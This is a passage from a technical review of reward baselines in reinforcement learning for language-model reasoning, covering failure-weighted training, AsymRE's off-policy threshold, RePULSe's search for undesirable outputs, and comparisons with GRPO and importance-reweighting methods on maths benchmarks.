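Zhu and colleagues split REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and −1 into two halves. One run trains only on correct responses, each with a weight of 1, and another trains only on incorrect responses, each with a weight of −1. With rewards of 0 and 1, these runs correspond to baselines of V = 0 and V = 1 on every prompt. They train Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, sampling eight responses to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems.

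They measure the results with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k at a large k shows how many problems the model can solve at all. Drawing only k samples gives a noisy estimate, so they draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

for each problem, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. This is the chance that k responses picked at random from the n include a correct one. If one response in four is correct, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@2 is 0.5.

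The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in per cent. AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 problems.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
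| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on failures alone comes within a point of GRPO and PPO at pass@1 and keeps the untrained model's pass@256. Training on successes alone lowers pass@256 by nearly six points. The AIME results are weaker evidence, because each problem accounts for 3.3 points and the failures-only model solves just one more problem than GRPO in 256 attempts.

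Qwen3-4B has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and the experiment trains it with that mode switched off. Training on failures alone brings its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0 per cent, about the same as GRPO's 93.9 and close to the 94.5 it scores with the mode on. Training on successes alone doesn't improve its pass@1.

### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain these results by what happens to the other options when the model learns from one sample. Suppose the model is choosing among four next tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.09 and 0.01. It picks the first, and the answer turns out wrong. With a step size of 1, the update lowers that token's logit by 0.5 and raises each of the other logits by that token's current probability. The new probabilities are about 0.30, 0.59, 0.10 and 0.01. Nearly all the probability lost by the first token goes to the second,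 which was already the next most likely.

Now suppose the model picks the second token and the answer is right. A step of the same size raises that token's probability from 0.4 to 0.65 and lowers all the others. The third token's probability falls from 0.09 to 0.07, even if it would also have led to a correct answer, whereas penalising the first token raised it. Training on successes therefore shifts probability toward the solutions the model happened to sample and away from alternatives that training on failures would preserve.

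A penalty also does little damage to tokens to which the model assigns high probability. An incorrect solution contains a lot of good grammar and sound arithmetic, and the penalty lowers the logit of a token with probability 0.99 by only 0.01.

This mechanism helps only if the plausible alternatives include a correct one. On the earlier hard prompt, where the correct answer had a probability of 0.001, penalising one wrong answer mostly raised the probability of the other wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested Qwen models, which are strong at reasoning before any reinforcement learning.

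### Equal on average

These results are puzzling because, on fresh samples, training on successes alone and training on failures alone have the same expected update. The two differ only in the baseline, which by Williams's theorem doesn't affect the expected update. The mechanism above describes single samples, and the difference disappears when averaged over all samples.

The experiment's result must therefore come from things the theorem leaves out. The training loss averages over response length and clips the importance weights. Training also splits each batch of 1,024 prompts into mini-batches of 256, so the last update uses samples that are three updates old. But sampling noise is probably the most important factor. If the model solves a problem every time, training on failures does nothing, while training on successes still reinforces whichever eight solutions were sampled. Those updates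 average to zero, but they make the policy drift at random, and it can settle on a few solutions, much as in Williams's example of a unit with two outputs and no baseline.

Using the group mean as the baseline also stops updates on a solved problem, because all the advantages are zero. Some of the damage from training on successes alone therefore comes from having no baseline, so not all of it is evidence that failures are more informative.

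Zhu and colleagues count it as an advantage that the penalty for a mistake stops once the model no longer makes it. The penalty stops only if the samples come from the current model, because a frozen behaviour policy keeps producing the mistake.

### Weighted-REINFORCE and AGPO

Weighted-REINFORCE trains on both successes and failures but multiplies the reward for successes by λ, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.1. A success then has a weight of 0.1 and a failure −1. Up to a common factor, this is equivalent to using a constant baseline of V = 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.91. On MATH, Weighted-REINFORCE matches PPO's pass@1 and has the best or joint-best pass@k for every k up to 64.

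A constant λ rewards a success on an easy problem as much as a rare success on a hard one. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *AGPO*, change this with Asymmetric Group Policy Optimization. With rewards of 1 and −1, a group mean of m and a group standard deviation of s, the advantage of a response is

(r − m)/√(s² + c²), minus 1 if the response is wrong.

The constant c, set to 2, limits the size of the first term. If one response in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 0.83 and each failure gets −1.12. If seven are correct, each success gets 0.12 and the failure gets −1.83. If all eight are correct, nothing changes. If all eight are wrong, each gets −1, whereas under GRPO the model would learn nothing from that group.

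These rules are easier to compare with AsymRE as baselines for rewards of 0 and 1, ignoring the overall scale:

| Share of responses correct | AsymRE, shift of −0.1 | AGPO | Weighted-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 7/8 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The methods disagree most on hard problems. There AsymRE almost ignores failures, while the other two learn mainly from them.

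Xu and colleagues also train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH. On the MATH test, AGPO reaches a pass@1 of 77.2 per cent, against 76.3 for Weighted-REINFORCE and 76.2 for GRPO. On AIME 2024, AGPO reaches 30.1, Weighted-REINFORCE 27.9 and GRPO 28.4. At pass@256 on MATH, AGPO and Weighted-REINFORCE both score 96.6 and GRPO scores 94.7. In this second experiment, Weighted-REINFORCE keeps its advantage over GRPO at large k but shows no clear advantage at pass@1.

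The experiments with c suggest that successes still matter. As c grows, the first term shrinks, and in the limit only the fixed penalty on failures remains. Raising c from 2 to 5 lowers pass@1 on all five benchmarks and barely changes pass@256.

AGPO's only test outside mathematics uses a model that judges whether adverts match search queries for the retailer JD.com. The share of irrelevant products among those the model rates fully relevant falls from 7.2 per cent to 5.8 with GRPO and to 5.4 with AGPO. Pass@4 falls from 84.2 to 83.7 with GRPO but rises to 85.0 with AGPO. AGPO's gains over GRPO are small but in the same direction as in the maths tests.

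### Gains that fade

Weighting failures heavily seems to work best for a limited time. Zhu and colleagues report that training on failures alone noticeably reduces performance after hundreds of gradient steps. They did not see this decline with Weighted-REINFORCE. Xu and colleagues saw a similar decline with AGPO when they removed the KL penalty, although AGPO without the penalty still gave their best results.

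*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the split on three models and got a less favourable result. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on failures alone only matched the pass@32 of DAPO, a variant of GRPO that uses both kinds of response. On a model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, training on either half alone did harm. On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on failures made no steady progress and eventually produced garbled text, because it kept moving probability away from likely tokens until irrelevant ones became common. Training on successes taught the model to guess answers without working them out.

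Tang and colleagues also favour failures, but by much less than Weighted-REINFORCE does. They multiplied the advantages of successes or failures by factors from 0.2 to 5, and got the best validation results when the multiplier for successes was half that for failures. For a success rate p, this is equivalent to a baseline of V = 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 on a problem the model solves half the time and 0.10 on one it solves 5 per cent of the time. Weighted-REINFORCE uses a baseline of 0.91 on both problems.

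In code generation, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, found that weighting failures more heavily gives fast early progress, but the reward then declines and GRPO catches up. They trained a 7-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model on 25,000 programming problems and offer an explanation based on the model's weights. Correct programs have similar internal representations, while incorrect ones vary widely. When the updates from many different failures are added together, most of them cancel, leaving a single common direction that discourages tokens that aren't code. The model learns this quickly but learns little else from the failures. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90 per cent of the change in weights was in the final layer.

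Decugis and colleagues list AsymRE among the methods that favour failures, but it does so only if the baseline shift is positive, and Arnal and colleagues recommend a negative one. Researchers also disagree about when to give failures extra weight. Zhu and colleagues suggest training on failures as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning, whereas Decugis and colleagues advise saving the extra weight for late in training.

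A weak starting model poses a different problem, because penalising failures can't steer the model towards correct answers it hardly ever produces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never solves an AIME 2025 problem on the first attempt, and none of the methods Xu and colleagues tried on it, including AGPO, made much progress.

### Samples that are bad on purpose

A stronger challenge to low baselines comes from work on safety, where the failures do come from another policy. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out that a widely used model may answer billions of queries, so even a one-in-a-million failure matters. Once bad outputs become rare, on-policy training does little to reduce them further. That is a convenient stopping point for a maths model, but in safety work it leaves the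 dangerous cases in place.

RePULSe trains a second model to find bad outputs. This model is trained to sample a response y in proportion to π(y)exp(−βr(y)), where π is the current policy, r is the reward, and a larger β puts more emphasis on low rewards. It therefore favors bad outputs that the current policy might still produce. Each update trains the main model on its own samples with REINFORCE and also lowers the log-probability it assigns to the bad samples.

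Zhao and colleagues first tried REINFORCE on the bad samples too, with their average reward as the baseline, but it worked poorly. Suppose the second model produces three responses equally often, with rewards of −10, −8 and −6. The mean is −8, so the advantages are −2, 0 and 2, and training reinforces the response with a reward of −6 because it is the least bad.

Training on bad samples with a baseline of −8 can harm a policy that already behaves well. Suppose the policy gives a good response, with a reward of 2, 97 per cent of the time and each of three bad responses 1 per cent of the time. The good response isn't in the samples, and its logit doesn't change at this baseline, but the logit of the least bad response rises by 0.67 per step of size 1. After seven steps, the two responses are about equally likely.

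Lowering the baseline to −9 makes the problem worse. The advantages become −1, 1 and 3, and the push on the good response is −0.97. By the limit-policy formula, training on these samples alone leads to a policy that gives the −6 response 83 per cent of the time and the −8 response 17 per cent of the time. Raising the baseline to 2 gives advantages of −12, −10 and −8, so all three bad responses lose probability and the good one gains it.

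Zhao and colleagues report that a high baseline helps. They explain that lowering the baseline amounts to adding imitation of the samples, so raising it subtracts imitation, which is desirable when the samples are bad. They then dropped the rewards from this part of the update and lowered the probability of every bad sample. In preliminary tests, a baseline equal to the current policy's average reward worked about as well as this.

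The RePULSe paper gives no figures for the failed baseline, so the argument rests mainly on algebra. The published experiments compare RePULSe with standard methods. In a test with two-token outputs, ordinary reinforcement learning quickly made bad outputs less likely and then stalled, while RePULSe continued to reduce them at nearly the same average reward. With models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average performance, including a KL penalty, and the frequency of bad outputs. It made half as many updates to the main model in these tests, to allow for the compute used by the second model. Whether it works on much larger models is unknown.

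### Whose failures they are

Zhu and colleagues train on-policy, where the failures are the model's own, so their results may not apply to AsymRE. Its low baseline is meant for failures sampled from a different policy, which Cao and colleagues describe as "not particularly worth learning from". Success with a baseline near 1 on fresh samples is little evidence of how that baseline would perform on stale ones.

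The argument that failures from another model are uninformative doesn't hold for RePULSe, which uses a second model to search for mistakes the current policy could still make. A failure is worth learning from if the current policy is likely to repeat it, and which model produced it is only a rough guide to that. The claim that stale failures are uninformative is therefore weakest for delayed updates, where the failures come from a recent copy of the model.

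But RePULSe is consistent with the improvement theorem, which guarantees a policy at least as good as the behaviour policy. In the example with a baseline of −9, the limit policy has an average reward of about −6.3, compared with −8 for the samples. The current policy started at about 1.7, however, so training made it worse even though it still beat the behaviour policy. Under delayed updates, the two policies are equal at the start of each round, so improving on the behaviour policy also improves the current policy. A low baseline is therefore suited to samples from a policy worth improving on, and RePULSe shows that it fails when someone has chosen the samples for being bad.

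A high baseline can also reinforce a bad response if the current policy already strongly prefers it. If the policy in the example gave the −6 response 97 per cent of the time, the same samples and the same baseline of 2 would raise that response's logit by about 7 in the first step. Penalizing the other two bad responses would lower their probability, and most of the probability they lost would go to the response the model already preferred. RePULSe guards against this by also training the main model on its own samples and by having the second model adjust its search as the main one changes. Plain AsymRE has neither protection during a round.

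For this reason, developers can't use the current policy's average reward as the baseline for stale data. If a model improves from 50 to 70 per cent correct during a round, that baseline rises to 0.7 while V^μ stays at 0.5, so the baseline is above the critical value.

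## Tests of the threshold on language models

The theorem places the threshold at V^μ for a single prompt and a tabular policy. A language model uses one set of parameters for thousands of prompts, and V^μ differs from prompt to prompt. Arnal and colleagues therefore adjust the baseline for each prompt before testing for the threshold in a language model.

### One critical value for all prompts

In the experiments, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The critical value, V^μ, is therefore −0.8 on a prompt that the behaviour policy solves 10 per cent of the time and 0.8 on one that it solves 90 per cent of the time. A constant baseline of 0 would be far above the critical value on the hard prompt and far below it on the easy one, so a single run would mix the two regimes.

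Subtracting each prompt's own V^μ solves this. The objective becomes the average over prompts x of

E_μ[log π(y|x) (r(y, x) − V^μ(x) − δV)],

and the critical value is δV = 0 on every prompt. In practice, the mean reward of eight responses to the prompt stands in for V^μ(x).

That mean is a rough estimate. On a prompt that the model solves half the time, its standard deviation is 0.35, more than three times the shift of 0.1 that Arnal and colleagues recommend. But the error doesn't move the threshold. Averaged over many groups of G responses, the update is

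(1 − 1/G) E_μ[∇log π(y)(r(y) − V^μ)] − δV E_μ[∇log π(y)].

The weights in the first term average to zero, so the total weight is −δV, which changes sign at δV = 0 for any group size. With eight responses, the first term is one eighth smaller, so a shift of −0.1 acts like a shift of −0.114 from the exact V^μ.

The table shows the weights for a group of eight at δV = −0.1.

| Correct responses | Baseline | Each success | Each failure |
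|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.10 | none | +0.10 |
| 1 | −0.85 | +1.85 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.60 | +1.60 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.10 | +1.10 | −0.90 |
| 7 | +0.65 | +0.35 | −1.65 |
| 8 | +0.90 | +0.10 | none |

With two correct responses, the group mean is −0.5, so the baseline is −0.6. The two successes have a total weight of 3.2 and the six failures a total of −2.4, which leaves a surplus of 0.8, the same as in every other row. At δV = 0, the totals would be 3 and −3.

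When no response in a group is correct, each failure gets a weight of +0.1, and training makes the model more likely to repeat it. This happens in 43 per cent of groups on a prompt that the behaviour policy solves 10 per cent of the time. At δV = 0, such a group has no effect on training. By contrast, *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* gives extra weight to prompts with few or no successes, and finds this most useful when reinforcement learning starts from a model without prior fine-tuning.

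Larger shifts in either direction change the sign of more weights. At a shift of −0.3, failures also get a positive weight when one response in eight is correct. At +0.3, successes get a negative weight when seven or eight are correct, so training makes the model less likely to give correct answers to its easiest prompts.

The two rewards here are 2 apart, so a shift of −0.1 is equivalent to −0.05 when the rewards are 0 and 1. Decugis and colleagues give the recommended shift as 0.01, which differs in both sign and size from the one in the AsymRE paper.

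### The training runs

Arnal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They used the 12,500 problems of MATH and a subset of NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems. The subset had 142,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They refreshed the behaviour policy every 250 gradient steps. Each step used 128 responses, enough for 16 prompts. They capped responses at 2,048 tokens.

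The MATH experiments covered eight values of the shift δV between −0.5 and 0.3, with three runs each for Llama 8B and Qwen 3B. Training was stable at all four negative values. Among these, training accuracy tended to rise as δV approached zero, and test accuracy did too, but less clearly. At zero and above, both accuracies collapsed, and they did so sooner for larger shifts. At exactly zero, the collapse came only at the end of the run, after roughly 1,700 steps or seven rounds.

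The paper presents accuracies as curves, without a table of final scores. Arnal and colleagues plot Llama 8B's test accuracy on a scale from 42 to 50 per cent, and its training accuracy from 0 to 70. Both scales for Qwen 3B run from 0 to 60. So for Llama 8B, the choice among negative shifts seems to change test accuracy by a few points at most, while a positive shift can ruin the model. For a developer who is unsure, a shift that is somewhat too low is safer than one that is too high.

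Because an average of three runs can hide one that behaves differently, Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B seven more times at δV = 0 and seven at −0.1. All seven runs at zero collapsed, and the runs at −0.1 stayed stable. If the shift made no difference, the chance that the seven collapses among the 14 runs would all occur at zero is 1 in 3,432.

A November 2025 revision added Llama 3B and the NuminaMath runs, which followed the same pattern. For Llama 8B on MATH, Arnal and colleagues also tracked the policy's entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. Entropy fell faster at higher baselines, which they interpret as the same loss of support they saw in the 100-armed bandit.

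### A threshold or a gradual change

Training collapsed at a shift of zero but not at −0.1, and the paper has no runs at shifts in between. The collapse at zero came late enough that training would have looked stable in runs half as long. If a lower baseline only delays the collapse, the apparent threshold depends on when the developer stops training. The seven runs at −0.1 lasted about 2,000 steps, which rules out a collapse soon after the one at zero, but training might still have collapsed in runs several times longer.

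*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on GSM8K for 80 steps, using samples up to 32 updates old. Training that ignored the staleness reached a final accuracy of 48 to 49 per cent, against 53 per cent for on-policy training. Despite the lower accuracy, the model didn't collapse during this short run.

The figure of 250 steps also probably overstates how stale the samples were. The learning rate for Llama 8B was 6 × 10⁻⁸, about a seventeenth of the rate in *DeepSeekMath*. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradients, so the size of each weight update depends mainly on the learning rate. By this rough measure, 250 steps moved the weights about as far as 15 steps at the *DeepSeekMath* rate. The divergence between the two policies at the end of a round would be a better measure of staleness, but Arnal and colleagues don't report it.

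All the published language-model results use N = 250, which leaves two predictions of the theory untested: longer rounds should require a lower baseline, and the shift should have no effect on the expected update when samples are fresh at every step. Testing the second prediction, by running the same shifts on-policy, would be more valuable. If a shift of +0.1 were harmless on-policy, stale samples would be the likely cause of the collapse. If the model still collapsed, the cause would be something else, such as the noise that a badly chosen baseline adds.

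### Accuracy falls where the theory predicts a rise

In the experiments, training accuracy begins to collapse at about the threshold where the theory predicts a change of behaviour, but the predicted change is different. With right-or-wrong rewards, a tabular policy trained at δV = 0 narrows to a single correct response, so its accuracy on the prompt should rise towards 100 per cent.

The theory can be just as favourable for shifts above zero. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, one correct, and the behaviour policy gives each a quarter of the time. The correct answer's a(y) is then 0.5 higher than that of each wrong answer at any baseline. Every starting policy therefore leads to the correct answer, by the theorem's condition, for any shift between 0 and 0.5, which includes all the positive shifts Arnal and colleagues tested.

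Arnal and colleagues' explanation is that a network needs variety across prompts and may overfit without it. Overfitting would explain high training accuracy with low test accuracy, but here both fell. Merely losing alternative solutions would also leave test accuracy about the same, because they test the model at a temperature of 0.1, where it almost always picks the most likely token. For test accuracy to collapse, the most likely solutions themselves must have become wrong.

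The explanation works better if varied answers help the model recover from the side effects of updates. An update on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, and could leave it giving the same wrong answer to some prompt every time. After the next refresh, all eight samples for that prompt would be failures, and at δV = 0 their weights would all be zero. No update on that prompt could then bring the correct answer back, and such errors can build up across prompts. A model that still finds the correct answer occasionally can recover, because one success among eight samples gets a weight of 1.75.

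In this version of the argument, a lower baseline helps by slowing the loss of variety. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) offers some support. Its analysis finds that REINFORCE concentrates probability on the answer that is already most likely, while likelihood training, which a lower baseline adds, tends to raise the probability of less likely answers.

The entropy curves don't show whether the loss of entropy causes the collapse or only accompanies it. Reinforcement learning often lowers entropy while accuracy improves. *BAPO* (2025) also shows that penalising a token that is already unlikely sharpens the distribution. A higher baseline penalises more heavily, so entropy would fall faster even if something else caused the collapse. One could test this by training at δV = 0 while keeping entropy up, for example with an entropy bonus. If the model still collapsed, the loss of entropy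 would not be the cause.

Another possible cause, from Le Roux and colleagues, is the unlimited push against stale failures. They argue that adjusting the baseline helps only by partly ignoring failures. But a shift of −0.1 reduces the weight of a failure only slightly, from −1 to −0.9 when half the responses are correct. The push against failures remains unlimited at that shift in every group with at least one success, yet collapses fell from seven out of seven to none. An unlimited push may be necessary for the collapse, but it can't be the whole cause.

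### The baseline within a response

The per-prompt correction gives every prompt the same critical value, but that value still changes over the course of a response, because the drift that Marek and Ryabinin identify depends on V_h − V. Here V_h is the expected reward given the text so far.

Take the group with two correct responses, where the baseline is −0.6. Suppose a response contains a mistake from which the behaviour policy never recovers, so V_h is −1. Every continuation earns the same reward, so only the drift remains. If the model had separate logits for each text, the push on the next token would be

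−0.4 (μ(token) − π(token)).

This is zero while the two policies agree. Once they differ, it increases the difference in whatever direction the current policy has already drifted, though nothing in the reward favours that direction. After a step that makes success certain, V_h is 1 and the coefficient is +1.6, which pulls the current policy back towards the behaviour policy.

If a quarter of the responses are on the successful path and the rest have failed, the average coefficient at δV = −0.1 is 0.25 × 1.6 − 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.1, the size of the shift. At δV = 0, the two coefficients would be 1.5 and −0.5, and their weighted average would be zero. The coefficient after a mistake is negative at both shifts, so training pushes the model away from the data there in both cases. If every text had separate logits, training would be unstable at those points with either shift. But a network shares its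 parameters across texts, so the pull toward the data at some points may restrain the drift at others. A small positive average might then be enough to keep training stable, which would fit the contrast between δV = 0 and δV = −0.1.

This is a conjecture, but work on a related method points to the same part of the response. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) trains on very stale samples in as few as four long stages. It finds that updates to the later tokens of responses with negative advantages destabilise training, and it drops those updates after a trigger point. Together with looser clipping, this matches or exceeds standard GRPO on five models in about half the time. If the same tokens cause the collapse in AsymRE, dropping their updates at δV = 0 should prevent it without changing the baseline.

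Response length is another reason not to expect the network's threshold to be exactly zero. The AsymRE loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a long response has more influence than a short one with the same weight. Responses that reached the 2,048-token limit presumably counted as failures, which would make failures longer on average. If the two correct responses have 300 tokens each and the six wrong ones have 600 each, the total weights on success and failure tokens balance at a shift of about −0.21. Training was stable at −0.1, so this calculation isn't an exact guide either, but it suggests that the safe margin may depend on how long the failures are.

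### The comparison with GRPO

In the revised paper, Arnal and colleagues compare AsymRE at δV = −0.1 with GRPO. They trained Llama 8B and Qwen 3B with both methods on MATH and NuminaMath, again refreshing the behaviour policy every 250 steps. On MATH, AsymRE learned faster and reached higher test accuracy. Arnal and colleagues call the comparison favourable but say definitive conclusions would need further testing.

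That caution is justified because the paper doesn't give the number of runs behind this comparison, or the clipping range and KL strength for GRPO. These two settings can matter a great deal on stale samples, as Fakoor and colleagues found with the clipping range, so a single untuned setting could make GRPO look much worse than it is. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, GRPO with a clipping range of 0.2 matched on-policy training on samples up to 32 updates old.

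The comparison is also weak evidence about the baseline's effect, because GRPO differs from AsymRE in its clipped weights and rescaled advantages too. GRPO uses the plain group mean as its baseline, the setting (δV = 0) at which AsymRE collapsed in every run. Arnal and colleagues describe GRPO as slower and less accurate but do not describe a collapse, so clipped weights may be enough to prevent one at that setting. Adding a shift of −0.1 to GRPO's baseline would test whether a lower baseline helps when the weights are clipped. Arnal and colleagues leave such combinations to future work.

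### Small models and right-or-wrong answers

All three models date from 2024 and have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their responses are shorter than those of newer reasoning models, which often write many thousands of tokens before they answer. Small differences between the current and behaviour policies can accumulate more over a longer response, so a margin of 0.1 may not work for longer responses. Other groups have since tried lowered baselines on newer models.

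Every task was a maths problem whose answer a program can check. Some Qwen2.5 models can complete MATH test problems from memory, which makes their absolute scores on that benchmark hard to interpret. This matters less for the threshold, because the experiments compare different shifts on the same model and the Llama models collapsed in the same way.

The rewards are a more serious limitation. With graded rewards, a baseline between V^μ and the second threshold, V0, can lose the best responses. The language-model runs can't test this because their rewards are right-or-wrong, which makes V0 equal to V^μ.

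Arnal and colleagues did not test the graded rewards that are normal when developers train a model on human preferences, where a second network scores each response. The scale of these scores is arbitrary, so a shift of −0.1 has no fixed meaning. In the paper's experiments, that shift is 5 per cent of the distance between the worst and best rewards. With scores that range over 10 points, it would be 1 per cent, and a developer would have to rescale the shift or search for a new value.

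The runs also do not show how much computation AsymRE can save. Arnal and colleagues suggest repeated training on the same responses for future research, but do not measure how much computation it would save or how it would affect accuracy.

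## How a lowered baseline compares with the alternatives

Arnal and colleagues compared AsymRE only with GRPO. Three later papers compared it, or a variant, with a wider range of methods. Their results give evidence on whether a lowered baseline works better than reweighting stale samples, why it works, and whether it keeps a model's answers varied.

### A shift or a reweighting at equal staleness

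*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* has the broadest comparison. It introduces a reweighting method called MinPRO and trains Qwen3-8B-Base on 17,000 maths problems, with eight responses per prompt and up to 20,480 tokens per response. Each batch of responses waits in a buffer for n global steps, of 16 parameter updates each, before the model trains on it. At n = 0, the current policy is up to 15 updates ahead of the policy that wrote the responses. The gap is 32 to 47 updates at n = 2 and 64 to 79 at n = 4.

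The learning rate here is about 17 times the one Arnal and colleagues used for Llama 8B. By the rough measure of learning rate times steps, 32 updates here move the weights about as far as 530 did in the AsymRE experiments, where each round lasted 250 steps. So n = 2 is probably the harsher test.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over seven maths benchmarks. The last column is for a 14-billion-parameter model.

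| Method | 8B, n = 0 | 8B, n = 2 | 8B, n = 4 | 14B, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 51.6 |
| AsymRE variant | – | 48.4 | 47.2 | – |
| SNIB | – | – | 49.1 | – |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 | 60.4 |
| VESPO | – | – | 55.1 | – |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 61.7 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 | 62.1 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 | 62.6 |

Apart from the AsymRE variant, these methods differ mainly in how they use importance ratios. GRPO clips a separate ratio for each token, while GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response. VESPO also weights whole responses, and SNIB normalises the weights. CISPO keeps every token but caps its weight. M2PO adapts the clipping to filter out unstable tokens. MinPRO multiplies a token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the tokens before it, then caps the result as CISPO does. If an early token has become a tenth as likely, each later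 token gets at most a tenth of the weight its own ratio would give it.

At n = 2 the AsymRE variant is on average two points ahead of GRPO and eleven behind MinPRO. It scores 79.2 against GRPO's 70.2 on MATH500 and is also ahead on GSM8K, Olympiad and Minerva, but it scores 58.8 against 63.3 on AMC23 and is behind on both AIME competitions. At n = 4 its MATH500 lead over GRPO shrinks to 0.2 points, and without GSM8K its average would be below GRPO's. GRPO's average is slightly higher at n = 4 than at n = 2, although staler data should not help, so gaps of half a point are probably noise.

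Staleness on this scale need not reduce accuracy much. GRPO loses 11 points between n = 0 and n = 2, but M2PO loses none by n = 2 and only 1.6 by n = 4. MinPRO still scores 57.2 at n = 16, when the responses are 256 to 271 updates old. There is no AsymRE run at n = 0, so it is unclear how much of its deficit comes from staleness.

The scores also come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its average on the same benchmarks, so a run can score well even if its training is unstable. The MinPRO paper shows CISPO's training collapsing on the 8B model, yet CISPO's best checkpoint scores 56.8. The main advantage Arnal and colleagues claim for a lowered baseline is stability, which peak scores barely reflect.

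### A much lower baseline than the original

The variant in this comparison differs from the algorithm that Arnal and colleagues recommend. It lowers the baseline by a fraction α of the distance between the group mean and the group's lowest reward, then divides the advantage by the group's standard deviation. The paper sets α to 0.5, so the baseline drops by half that distance, not by 0.5.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the baseline in a mixed group becomes half the success rate. The shift is then −0.06 when one response in eight is correct, −0.25 when four are and −0.44 when seven are. On the same scale, Arnal and colleagues recommend a shift of −0.05 for every prompt. The variant therefore adds about five times as much imitation when four responses are correct and nearly nine times as much when seven are. According to the theory, a baseline that low should be safe but slow, which is a drawback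 in a run of 1,920 updates.

The variant also removes the constant shift's effect on groups whose responses all get the same reward. If all eight responses are wrong, the mean equals the minimum, so the baseline stays at the mean and every weight is zero. The original would give each failure a small positive weight.

The MinPRO paper describes the change to the advantage but does not say whether the run kept GRPO's clipping and importance weights. If it did, the experiment tested GRPO with a lowered baseline, and the change added 2.0 points at n = 2 and 0.2 at n = 4. The result would then be weak evidence about AsymRE without clipping, because the clipping may have limited both methods.

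### Clipping matters more than the weights around it

Yao and colleagues separated the effects of clipping and importance weights, the two parts of GRPO's correction, by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with stale samples. Plain REINFORCE with the group mean as its baseline collapsed. This method is AsymRE with a shift of zero, so the run reproduces the collapse that Arnal and colleagues saw at that setting, with a smaller model and different software. Adding clipping prevented the collapse, and adding importance weights as well made almost no difference.

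With a narrow clipping range, GRPO learns more slowly as the data get staler, because more tokens fall outside the range. Yao and colleagues widened the range from the usual 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0, without importance weights, and training sped up while remaining stable. In a stress test where every sample came from the initial model, the wider range made training faster but less stable. Raising GRPO's learning rate without widening the range did not produce the same speedup.

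This makes GRPO a weak comparison on stale data. In the MinPRO experiments, GRPO used a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.28 and scored ten points lower at n = 2 than CISPO, which capped weights only at 5. AsymRE beat GRPO in the original experiments, but that is modest evidence for a lowered baseline, because wider clipping might have done as well.

The finding that importance weights are dispensable is compatible with MinPRO's results. Within a narrow range, most weights are close to 1, so removing them changes little. They can matter more when the range is wide and the responses run to thousands of tokens. The clearest evidence here that reweighting itself helps is the comparison between MinPRO and CISPO, which use the same cap and differ only in the extra factor for earlier tokens. MinPRO is ahead by 2.6 points at n = 2 and 1.7 at n = 4.

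This result is not evidence for exact reweighting, though. The exact correction for a token is the product of all the ratios up to it. Replacing MinPRO's factor with that product, while keeping the cap, lowered the average at n = 4 from 58.3 to 52.7. A geometric mean of the ratios scored 57.3. MinPRO, the best of these corrections, is deliberately crude. It also shrinks updates a great deal, with an average token weight between 0.20 and 0.25, compared with about 1 under CISPO.

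Reweighting is ahead on present evidence, but none of these papers compares it with unclipped AsymRE with a tuned shift. A fair test would combine several shifts, including zero, with each of three treatments: no correction, wide clipping alone, and MinPRO's weights. It would run every combination at several levels of staleness and report both final and peak scores. If a shift of −0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale helped only in the uncorrected runs, the shift would be a simple substitute for clipping. If it helped under all three treatments, it would make sense to combine the shift with a correction.

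### Favouring successes or staying near the data

If the imitation account is right, OPMD's squared penalty, which ignores rewards, should work about as well as a lowered baseline. Yao and colleagues compared the two in an appendix by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with OPMD and with AsymRE at a shift of −0.1.

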